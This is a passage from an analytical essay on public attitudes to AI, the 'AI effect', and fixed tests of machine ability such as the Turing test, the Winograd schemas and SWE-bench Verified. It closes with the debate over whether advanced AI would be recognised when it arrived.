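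Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that the level total hides opposite trends by age. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell in every wave, from 59% to 56%, 52% and then 47%. Each age group is only part of the sample, so a change of a few points means little, but a steady fall of twelve points is probably real. The fall in the older group fits the view that people get used to AI, but that view would also have to explain why under-30s, who use the technology more, have become more worried.

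Pew's question also covers much more than the three fears about advanced AI. A person who dislikes talking to a chatbot at the bank can truthfully say they are concerned. The question about work is closer to one of those fears. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 61% to 73% among under-30s.

These results don't rule out that using chatbots calms people. Concern might have risen further if fewer people had tried them, or new users might have relaxed while everyone else grew more anxious. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could in principle compare the same people before and after they first used a chatbot, which would be much better evidence than the national totals.

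### People who use it and people who don't

Comparing users with non-users at one moment gives a different result. In Gallup's survey, people who said they had used an AI product in the past week were generally more positive about AI's effects than people who said they had not. This difference alone does not show that using AI reassures people.

But users and non-users were different to begin with. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of adults never used chatbots, including roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next. If worried people stay away from chatbots, users will be less worried on average even if using a chatbot changes nobody's mind. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025)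 also found that concern was associated with having used a language model, as well as with trust in science, gender, and whether people favour precaution or unrestricted innovation.

Gallup's comparison has a further problem. It counted people as users if they said they had used AI, but nearly everyone had used at least one of the six products. When Gallup grouped people by how many of the products they used, heavier users were more hopeful about AI in medicine: 63% of those using five or six products were positive, compared with 54% of those using fewer than three. Heavier users were also more worried about false information, which 75% of the heaviest users and 64% of the lightest expected AI to make worse.

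The link between use and optimism does not hold across age groups. Young adults use AI most, but 48% of Americans under 30 told Pew that AI would be bad for society over the next twenty years, compared with 37% of those over 50. In Gallup's survey, 78% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm people's chances of getting good jobs, compared with 45% of those aged 65 and over. Retired people have less to lose from a bad job market, so these differences may have little to do with familiarity.

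Many people also judge the chatbots available now separately from what later AI might do. In the Pew survey of February 2026, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. But 40% expected AI to be bad for society, 16% expected it to be good, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly.

### Redrawing what makes people special

Larry Tesler attributed the AI effect to human pride. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford, tested a similar idea in a 2023 paper with five studies and 5,111 participants. They had noticed that conversations about AlphaGo's victories drifted towards what AI could not yet do.

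*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main experiments. Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes and expected people to think that AI shared ten of them: doing computations, using language, implementing rules, forecasting the future, using logic, communicating, recognising faces, remembering things, sensing temperatures and detecting sounds. The other ten were meant to be distinctively human: having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, desires, a personality and relationships, being moral, being spiritual, and feeling happiness and love.

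In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each of the twenty attributes. They rated humans higher on all of them, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones, which confirmed the division between the two kinds of attribute. Oddly, they put humans ahead even at computation and memory, though they may have been considering more than accuracy.

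About 800 people then read one of two articles, "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or a piece about the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. One later study tested whether thinking of any nonhuman thing in human terms would have the same effect, and another tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, merely mentioning that AI was advancing produced the effect.

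Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes humans share with machines, but this did not happen. People who had read about machines using logic thought logic was as essential to being human as before. In Tesler's explanation, pride makes people value what machines cannot do and disown what machines can do. The experiments support the first part but not the second, which most resembles moving the goalposts.

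Santoro and Monin called their finding the "AI Effect", a name also used for the claim that the label "AI" recedes, and this has caused some confusion. Their participants rated what makes somebody human, not whether a machine that uses logic is intelligent or should be called AI. A person could decide that love matters more than logic to being human and still call AlphaGo AI.

The participants also gave their ratings soon after reading, so the results are weak evidence about what happens as people get used to AI. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that the participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They ask whether people who now use these tools every day still feel threatened, but don't answer the question.

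Machines that seem to have feelings may produce a different reaction. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports five main studies on virtual assistants and robots. When a machine appeared to understand and express emotion, people credited it with more of a mind, judged it and humans to be more alike, and so saw *other people* as less human. This did not happen when the machine was only good at thinking. People drew a sharper contrast between humans and the machine only when it had abilities no human could have. Santoro and Monin's participants defended humanity by stressing feelings and personality. If machines come to seem as if they have these too, people might value those traits less in humans instead of turning to some other trait.

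### Understanding and magic

Turing's 1948 remark that we see little intelligence in what we can explain was about understanding, which can be studied separately from habit. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) measured what people know about AI with multiple-choice tests and compared it with their willingness to use it. Most people expect knowledge and willingness to go together. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

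Tully and colleagues found the opposite when they compared an index of AI skills across 27 countries with answers to an Ipsos survey from late 2021, such as whether AI products make life easier. When one country's skills score was twice another's, agreement was on average about six percentage points lower. Adjusting for national income, education and life expectancy reduced this difference to under four points. Richer and poorer countries differ in many ways that this adjustment can miss, so the six studies of individuals are more informative.

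In those studies, American undergraduates who did worse on the test were more willing to have a chatbot write their assignments. In an online sample of 401 adults, people with lower scores had used AI tools more often over the previous six months. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population, those with lower scores were more inclined to agree that AI seems magical. This perception statistically accounted for some of their greater willingness to have AI do tasks such as writing a funny story.

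Tully and colleagues' proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. They tested this using Santoro and Monin's two lists of attributes. People who knew less were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need distinctively human attributes, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks that need only shared ones, such as logic or computation. This fits the explanation, because people don't find it amazing that a computer can calculate.

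These results separate the effect of understanding from the effect of habit better than the historical cases do. If repeated use made AI seem less magical, the most frequent users should find it the least magical. But in one study, the people who scored lowest on understanding of AI used it most, and in two others, the lowest scorers found it most magical. The comparison is indirect because the samples were different, but it suggests that people can use a machine every week for months and remain impressed if they don't learn how it works.

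One study of 1,000 people also measured fear. Participants said how far they agreed, for example, that AI will turn against humans or make them obsolete. People who knew less about AI were more afraid of it, although they were also keener to use it and more in awe of it. They also thought it less capable at tasks such as driving a car and composing a song. The differences were modest. Answering ten more of the seventeen knowledge questions correctly went with a fear score about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale.

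These studies therefore only partly support Turing's remark. People who knew more about AI saw it as less magical, as he would have expected, but they also gave machines more credit for what they can do. They were also less afraid, which is some evidence that understanding AI reduces fear. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to learn about AI, and people who are less afraid of a subject may be more willing to study it. How afraid people are also doesn't settle whether the fear is justified.

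### What explanations do

A more direct test of Turing's remark is to explain a system to some people and not to others. The results so far are mixed, and none quite matches what he described.

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI assistant built into an online platform. Of the participants who got a short rationale for the assistant's output, 75.4% noticed it, but it hardly changed how intelligent they thought the assistant was. However, a short rationale tells people why they got a particular answer and may teach them nothing about how the machine works, whereas Turing was thinking of someone who could predict what the machine would do next.

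An explanation can even make a machine seem more intelligent. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study in which robots explained their actions in different ways, one of them by showing only the numbers that determined its actions. This robot was in a sense the most transparent, but people without a background in AI could not understand the numbers and took their "cryptic incomprehensibility" as a sign of intelligence. This supports the other half of Turing's remark, that we see a mind where we cannot follow what is going on. People with a background in AI were also too impressed, perhaps because they did not understand these particular numbers either. To them, mathematics had an "aura of intelligence", and they supposed that the numbers might be useful later.

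People's views of a system also depend on how others introduce it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. One video presented the models as companions, and another explained the text-generation task they are trained to do. The companion video affected which mental capacities people attributed to the models, from having intentions to feeling tired. The models were the same, so at least some of the credit people give a machine comes from the way others talk about it.

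Brief contact with a machine can also lead people to credit it with more mental capacity. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's capacity to plan and to feel, then rated both higher after seeing three prompts with its replies. Three replies give only a first impression, and years of daily use could have the opposite effect.

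In one study, 975 Americans rated 26 things, from a rock to an adult human. They thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as the rock. But they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, even though they thought AI systems in general had much less of a mind than a chimpanzee. People can evidently take seriously the harm a machine might do while believing it has almost no inner life, whereas the never-arrives argument requires fear to depend on crediting the machine with one.

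### The links nobody has tested

The psychological version of the never-arrives argument is that people get used to a machine, so they stop calling it AI, and so they stop connecting it with what they feared. The surveys support only a weaker version of the first step, that people often don't apply the word to AI they use every day. Nobody seems to have followed the same people long enough to see whether they stop using the word.

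There is even less research on the second link, from losing the label to losing the fear. The nearest thing to a test is a small experiment in GovAI's survey. Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether they agreed that a technology requires careful management, and randomly varied whether the statement mentioned AI, robots or both. Overall, 82% agreed, and the wording made no detectable difference. But "robots" also sounds alarming, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a system without an alarming name.

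A better experiment would describe the same system to every participant, such as a program that can find and exploit weaknesses in a hospital's network without human help. Half would read that it is AI, and the rest that it is security software. If the second group were much less worried, the label would affect fear, and people could become complacent as the label recedes. Equal worry in both groups would mean that people fear the capability, largely regardless of what it is called. The experiment would be cheap to run, and the milder form of the never-arrives argument depends on the result.

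The last step, that feared AI will never *seem* to be here, depends on people continuing to postpone its arrival. GovAI's respondents did not postpone it; their median estimate was about a 54% chance that, within ten years, machines would be able to do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Twelve percent of respondents expected the consequences to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Surveying the same people again after ten years would show whether they think such machines have arrived, and whether those who were afraid still are.

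## Tests fixed in advance: what machines have and have not reached

Repeating GovAI's survey in ten years would show what people then think of machines, but finding out what the machines can do requires testing them. Turing (1950) made much the same distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that if the answer to "Can machines think?" depended on how people commonly use the words, one would have to look for it in "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll". He thought that was absurd, so he replaced the question with a game that a machine could win or lose.

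A usable fixed criterion specifies a task, a judge, a standard and a date. The claim "Machines will never really write" specifies none of these, so no machine-written story could refute it. A sceptic could instead predict that the editors of a particular magazine will reject every machine-written story submitted under a human name before 2030. That prediction could turn out false, and it can be checked without deciding whether the machine is AI. But it could also turn out false because the editors were careless. A machine can pass a test without having the ability its designers meant to test, and most of the serious disputes about tests of AI are about whether this has happened.

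### Turing's terms

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Turing gave two standards. Early in his paper, he asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in a parlour game where a man tries to pass for a woman. Later, he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions. He specified that the computer would have a memory of about 10⁹ binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes.

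Gonçalves argues that Turing meant the game as a thought experiment and that sceptics, in effect, chose the task. Until 1949 Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence. His critics Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi were unimpressed by chess because it follows rules, and they demanded mastery of human language. So Turing gave them a test of conversation. Letting critics choose the test is sensible, since they cannot easily complain about it afterwards. Some sceptics had therefore rejected chess almost half a century before Deep Blue won.

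Early attempts to run the Turing test did not help its reputation. From the early 1990s, the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner offered an annual prize for chatbots, and the program PC Therapist won it three times in a row. In 1995, Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize" and spare everyone the publicity.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025) reports the best-known modern result. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple script from the 1960s, to check the interrogators, since their failure to spot other machines would mean little if they could not spot even ELIZA.

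Some of the language models got a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table combines results from both groups of participants, across 1,023 games.

| Machine | Interrogators who took it for the human | Interrogators who were right |
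|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance. By that standard, only the two models with a persona passed reliably, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three-quarters of the time. Turing's forecast was easier to meet, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met it overall even without the persona, because interrogators were right less than 70% of the time. The undergraduates, however, were right slightly more than 70% of the time against both. The forecast came true about 25 years late, on machines with thousands of times the memory Turing expected.

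The 70% line looks rather easy to meet, because ELIZA missed it by only seven points. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Five minutes is also short, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 15-minute conversations. ELIZA's share fell to 17%, but interrogators still took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56% of the time, when both models used the persona.

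Whoever wrote the persona may deserve some of the credit. Gonçalves reads Turing as excluding machines engineered specifically to pass, and a paragraph telling the model to be shy and use slang comes close to that. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a language model without any would fail trivially by identifying itself as a machine.

A later experiment mostly avoids the difficulty. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and had the model write its own instructions. Before collecting data, they registered a prediction that the model would fail, because they ran the game in Finnish. The model had presumably seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. The games had no time limit and took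 between 30 and 100 minutes. Judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

That counts as a pass on the terms they had set, but 36 games is a small sample. A result like this would not be very surprising even if judges could really pick out the human about 60% of the time. The judges' reasons are more informative. They often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were wrong more often than right when they judged by language. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models.

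Machines have done less well when they have to speak. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that people judging recorded dialogues classified them correctly about 73% of the time. The set-up differs too much from Turing's for a direct comparison, but passing in text evidently does not guarantee passing in speech.

### What a pass is worth

*RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models routinely pass the imitation game in casual settings, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. The main objection, that people are easily fooled, is as old as ELIZA and so precedes the result by about sixty years. A critic who said in 1970 that a pass would prove little is being consistent in saying so now, though some other people may have moved the goalposts.

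The transcripts give the objection some support. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Most made small talk, or asked about feelings and opinions. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a partner was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. A machine might now be identified by how much it knows, rather than by its stupidity, as it would have been in 1950.

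The test's demotion matters less for fears of AI than it seems, though, because a machine that can pass it could do harm whether or not it is intelligent. Jones and Bergen point out that the test directly measures whether a machine can make people falsely believe they are talking to a person. That ability would be useful to fraudsters, propagandists, and firms that want to replace staff who deal with customers by text.

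### A wager that runs to 2029

Anyone who finds five minutes too short can wait for a harder version. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to do two things:

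- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- get a median ranking for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three people.

A three-person committee picks the judges. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. The committee's main duty is to prevent cheating. The rules define "human" as a person of the kind that existed in 2001, without implants or genetic enhancement, in case people are enhanced before a machine passes the test.

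The wager also lets the two men amend the rules if these turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. After a machine passed, the loser could use the last ground to argue that the test had never detected intelligence. But both men must agree to any change, or the committee must if one of them is unavailable, so neither can change the rules alone.

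The bet is still open. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000 and recounts that Kurzweil declined to claim victory in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test. Claiming victory would have helped his side, so his refusal is better evidence that he means to keep to the terms than any strictness towards the other side would be. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 forecasters put the chance that Kurzweil wins at 85%, in response to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Matthew_Barnett, 2020).

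Neither Jones and Bergen's result nor the Finnish one settles the bet. The bet's two hours are eight times as long as their longest conversations, and a committee would presumably choose judges who know what to ask. Jones and Bergen say that longer games or expert judges might make the test harder.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that would not rely on fooling anyone. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, presents it as an alternative to Turing's test. The machine is given a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and must identify what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer. People do this without noticing, but it seems to require knowing how objects fit into containers.

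Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the test uses one of the pair at random. This rules out many simple tricks. For example, a program that always picks the most recently mentioned noun will be right for one sentence and wrong for its twin, so it will score 50%, the same as guessing. A person should score close to 100%. The designers also excluded pairs that a program could solve from word associations. They would not accept a sentence in which a racing car overtakes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

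*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than chance at a contest in 2016. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 problems, using a language model with extra training on similar puzzles. By November another group had reached 90.1%.

The designers meant a machine to score close to 100% before anyone credited it with human-level ability, and 90% arguably falls short. Davis, Leora Morgenstern (Levesque's other co-author) and their colleagues could have held out for a higher score, but they declared the test defeated. They then said that passing it was no substitute for common sense, let alone intelligence.

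Withdrawing a test after a machine has beaten it is what the AI effect would predict, but other people had objected to this test while machines were still failing it. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who had apparently learned from chess, emailed Davis to warn that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. The same year, the researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack the problem, as Kocijan later did while a graduate student. Kocijan and colleagues name these critics and concede that they were right.

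### Reasons for dropping a test

A test is useful if a machine with the ability in question is much more likely to pass than a machine without it. For example, using invented numbers, someone in 2011 might have given a program with common sense a 90% chance of solving Levesque's puzzles and a program without it a 5% chance. A pass would then favour common sense by eighteen to one. If enormous amounts of text and some practice on similar puzzles turn out to give a program without common sense a 60% chance, a pass favours common sense by only three to two, and it is reasonable to drop the test.

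Whether the rise from 5% to 60% is justified depends on the reason for it. A critic might find that the program fails when the puzzles are reworded, or that the answers were in its training data. Those are good reasons because they would count against the test whatever anyone thought of machines. A critic might instead argue that the test must be faulty because a machine passed it and machines have no common sense. That argument assumes its conclusion. No test could satisfy a critic who reasons this way, and they should say so beforehand.

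A critic's objection carries more weight if it was made before the result, as Hofstadter's was. Some critics, including Charles Ortiz in 2013, also proposed a stricter test in which programs would have to explain their choice of answer. This requirement would have made the test harder in 2019, but today's chatbots will explain almost anything on request, so a critic would now have to say what a good explanation looks like.

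Dropping a test for good reasons does not show that the machine lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. People can easily forget this when they hear that a famous benchmark was worthless.

### A benchmark that wore out

SWE-bench Verified was both too generous and too strict as a test. It consists of 500 real problems from twelve open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and automatic tests that it cannot see check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after experienced engineers screened it, and for about eighteen months it was a standard way to compare models' programming ability.

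In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not consistently solved and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the hidden tests rejected correct answers. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail.

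About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are flawed. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models were already near it. Flawed problems would then account for most of the remaining 19%, so that figure would greatly overstate what machines could not do.

The scores were also too high because the problems and their solutions had been online for years. OpenAI used one model to prompt others about the problems. Given a fragment of a description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix exactly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, at least one of them by using memorized details of a later version of the software.

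Others criticized what the test measured. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review changes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have refused to add many of these changes to the software. The research group Epoch AI now marks the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

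OpenAI had a commercial interest in how the test ranked it against its rivals, but anybody who can read code can check the examples it gave. It also named a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which its own models could do badly. By the standards that apply to Levesque's puzzles, this is a respectable way to retire a test. But a fixed criterion can become less reliable even if its wording never changes. Once the questions have leaked, the same score no longer means the same thing, and somebody has to write new questions and keep them private.

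### The argument moves to AGI

Machines have passed the tests based on chess, conversation and pronouns, so people now argue mostly about artificial general intelligence. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, Musser reports that OpenAI presented its new model Astra as a sign that AGI might have arrived or be about to. Musser thinks the meaning of the term has shifted so much that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions and still lack essential faculties by others. He also notes that researchers used to redraw the boundary after each advance to keep machines and people apart, whereas the leading companies are now trying to remove it. Companies that raise money by promising AGI have a reason to say it is near, and human pride gives people a reason to deny that.

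Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and skill as one thing. The first large language models were general even though they were not very good, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but only at arithmetic. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes this distinction to Musser and concludes from it that AGI arrived with language models, as he argued in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. Predicting the next word of any text requires a lot of knowledge about the world, and a model that can do it will attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

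Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, disagrees. He would expect a truly intelligent system to learn better than a person from less reading, without needing the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, who also worked on AGI in that period, finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark, though most of his human colleagues might also fail that standard.

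Two other attempts define their terms more explicitly. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition that scores a machine against a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and hearing, each worth ten points out of a hundred. GPT-5 scored just under 60 and did worst at storing new long-term memories. In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI has already been reached. They point out that no person is good at everything, so gaps in a machine's abilities should not disqualify it.

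The two positions disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Both sides could agree that current models are excellent at mathematics and poor at remembering last week's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues count the weak memory as a shortfall from AGI, while Chen and colleagues count it as the kind of gap that people also have. The scored version is more useful for following progress because anyone can see where a model loses points and watch for improvement. But its weights are a choice, and a model could prove famous theorems and break into computer networks yet stay below 100 for years because it is bad at one thing. For someone worried about network break-ins, only the part of the score that bears on that ability matters.

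In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared this to driving to the Bay Area. The closer people get, the more they disagree about where its boundary is. Nobody in Chicago argues about whether a town an hour south of San Francisco counts, because it makes no difference to the journey from there.

Irving's comparison with a driver heading for the Bay Area suggests that quarrels over whether AGI is here are a sign that it is close. They are some evidence, since nobody had this quarrel about Deep Blue, but money and publicity would also produce quarrels. Irving's driver also has a map and is on a road that leads to the Bay Area, while Mitchell's complaint about first steps was that AI researchers might have neither. The comparison works best as advice to fix a criterion in advance. Somebody who has one does not need to know where AGI begins, just as a driver with a street address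 does not need to know where the Bay Area begins.

### Theorems and everyday programming

In March 2026, Klowden and Tao wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that resolving deep mathematical conjectures was still "out of reach of a completely autonomous AI", but they thought it very plausible that AI would soon be a great help to people trying to resolve them. Terence Tao is among the most eminent living mathematicians, and both judgements were reasonable at the time.

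In July, Fortune reported that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old algebra problem. Olivia Buzek of IBM attributed the solution to the model trying more things. Klowden and Tao's judgement may still hold, because they were writing about an AI that works without human help, and people may have guided the work on the conjecture.

An open conjecture is about as fixed as a criterion can be. Somebody wrote it down before the machine tried it, no answer existed to leak, and a proof or counterexample is equally valid whoever found it. Someone can still deny that the machine understood any algebra. Klowden and Tao foresaw this reaction and partly shared it. They wrote that even if AI gave great help with deep conjectures, they would hesitate to call it genuinely intelligent thought. Their forecast about AI's ability could therefore come true without changing their view of the label.

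Results in programming are more mixed. METR had maintainers review code changes written by AI models, and they would have rejected many of them even though all had passed automatic tests. That finding dates from March 2026 and covers only three projects, and newer models may do better. Even so, it bears more directly than any theorem on the fear that machines will displace human work. Part of the difference is that a proof is either valid or not, whereas a maintainer also has to decide whether a change suits the project. Much paid work calls for this kind of judgement, so machines would need it to meet GovAI's definition of advanced machines, which covers almost all of today's economically relevant tasks.

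### Gaps, and what is left of "never"

Theologians speak of a "god of the gaps" when people credit God only with what science has not explained, which leaves God with less to do each time science advances. Similarly, defining human thought as whatever machines cannot do leaves less of it each time machines improve. Klowden and Tao write that, for now, one can still look for an ability to explain and defend the creative process behind a proof or an artwork. They then ask whether we would have to move the goalposts again if machines learned to do that too.

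In 1950 Turing discussed the objection to thinking machines that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people seldom gave reasons for the objection and were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useless outside a narrow purpose. He compared this to an English child who has met only English speakers deciding that it is silly to learn French.

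The usual reply is that the early tests were poor proxies for general ability, and the record mostly supports this. Deep Blue could only play chess. The programs that beat Levesque's puzzles had been trained on similar ones, and GPT-4.5 owed much of its success to a persona that used plenty of slang. So people were often right to lower their opinion of these tests. But the weakness of a test is no evidence that machines will not reach general ability. If anything, it should make a sceptic less certain, because machines' earlier failures on the test were poor evidence too. Machines scored at chance on Levesque's puzzles in 2016 and 90% three years later.

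These results are a problem for the bolder form of the never-arrives argument, the claim that advanced AI will never exist. Machines have repeatedly reached what people wrote down in advance as real AI, while the argument's appeal rests on a feeling that real AI always stays out of reach. The machines usually got there later than predicted. Simon predicted ten years for chess and it took forty, and Turing predicted fifty for conversation and it took about seventy-five. Those delays are serious errors in the forecasts, but they don't support the claim that advanced AI will never arrive.

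None of this shows that the kind of AI people fear is coming. Simon's forecast that machines would do any work a man can do has still not come true after more than sixty years, and settling a conjecture in algebra does not by itself threaten anyone. Passing Turing tests bears most directly on these fears, because impersonation is already useful to criminals.

Sceptics and people who fear advanced AI could both make more use of the tests that machines have not passed. For example, no machine has yet passed the Turing test on Kurzweil and Kapor's terms. If one does, that statement will become false on a particular day, whether or not people call the machine AI.

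## Whether dangerous AI would be recognised when it came

The statement "no machine can do this" can become false on a particular day without anybody changing their plans. So one version of the never-arrives argument survives the logical objection, which is that advanced AI may arrive with the capabilities people feared and still not seem to have arrived. Some writers find this reassuring, because a technology that arrives gradually gives people time to adapt. Others find it alarming, because people don't prepare for a danger they haven't noticed.

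### Time to adapt

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), make the fullest case for comfort in *AI as Normal Technology*. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, meaning that it will change the economy over decades, as those did, and that people can and should stay in control of it.

They argue that an invention takes effect in steps, each of which takes time however fast the one before it went. Researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws eventually change to make full use of them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and people making simple apps for themselves as early use. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it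 in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody who saw the bomb explode could doubt that its builders had succeeded, and it changed world politics almost at once. They expect that no particular level of AI capability will have such sudden effects, and that people will only be able to say in retrospect that a system was AGI. They therefore agree that nobody will be able to name the day AGI arrived, but for economic reasons, not because of how people use words. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that their views also cover similar technologies "even if they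 are not referred to as AI".

On jobs, they argue that "humans are a moving target". As machines make some tasks cheap, people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, much as the label "AI" is said to move to whatever machines cannot yet do. GovAI's criterion covers only today's tasks, so machines could meet it while most people still had jobs made up of other tasks. Someone who fears unemployment should therefore watch employment as well as capability.

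On safety, they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A model may have the skill to run a power station, but it cannot do so unless somebody connects it. They expect businesses to avoid handing over control without oversight, because accidents are expensive, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive.

### The most aggressive adopters

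The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI that does AI research soon leads to superintelligence. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals still lack a good sepsis predictor, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. They mostly did so without waiting for hospital approval. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

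These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so they are compatible with the low share of working hours. The group's better point is that its forecast requires only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI. If an AI company uses its models to build better ones, it doesn't have to wait for the results to spread through the economy before the next model is more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine, such as the time that experiments on people take. But they concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and they want early warning systems for it.

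They also concede in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal who wants to shut down a hospital's computers needs no training programme or change in the law. Their answer to misuse is resilience, which means making likely targets harder to damage and quicker to recover. They would help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix weak points, and would screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully. This is sensible, but somebody has to pay for it and do it in time, and they describe the US government's record as underwhelming. The argument from slow adoption is therefore much more reassuring about jobs than about catastrophe.

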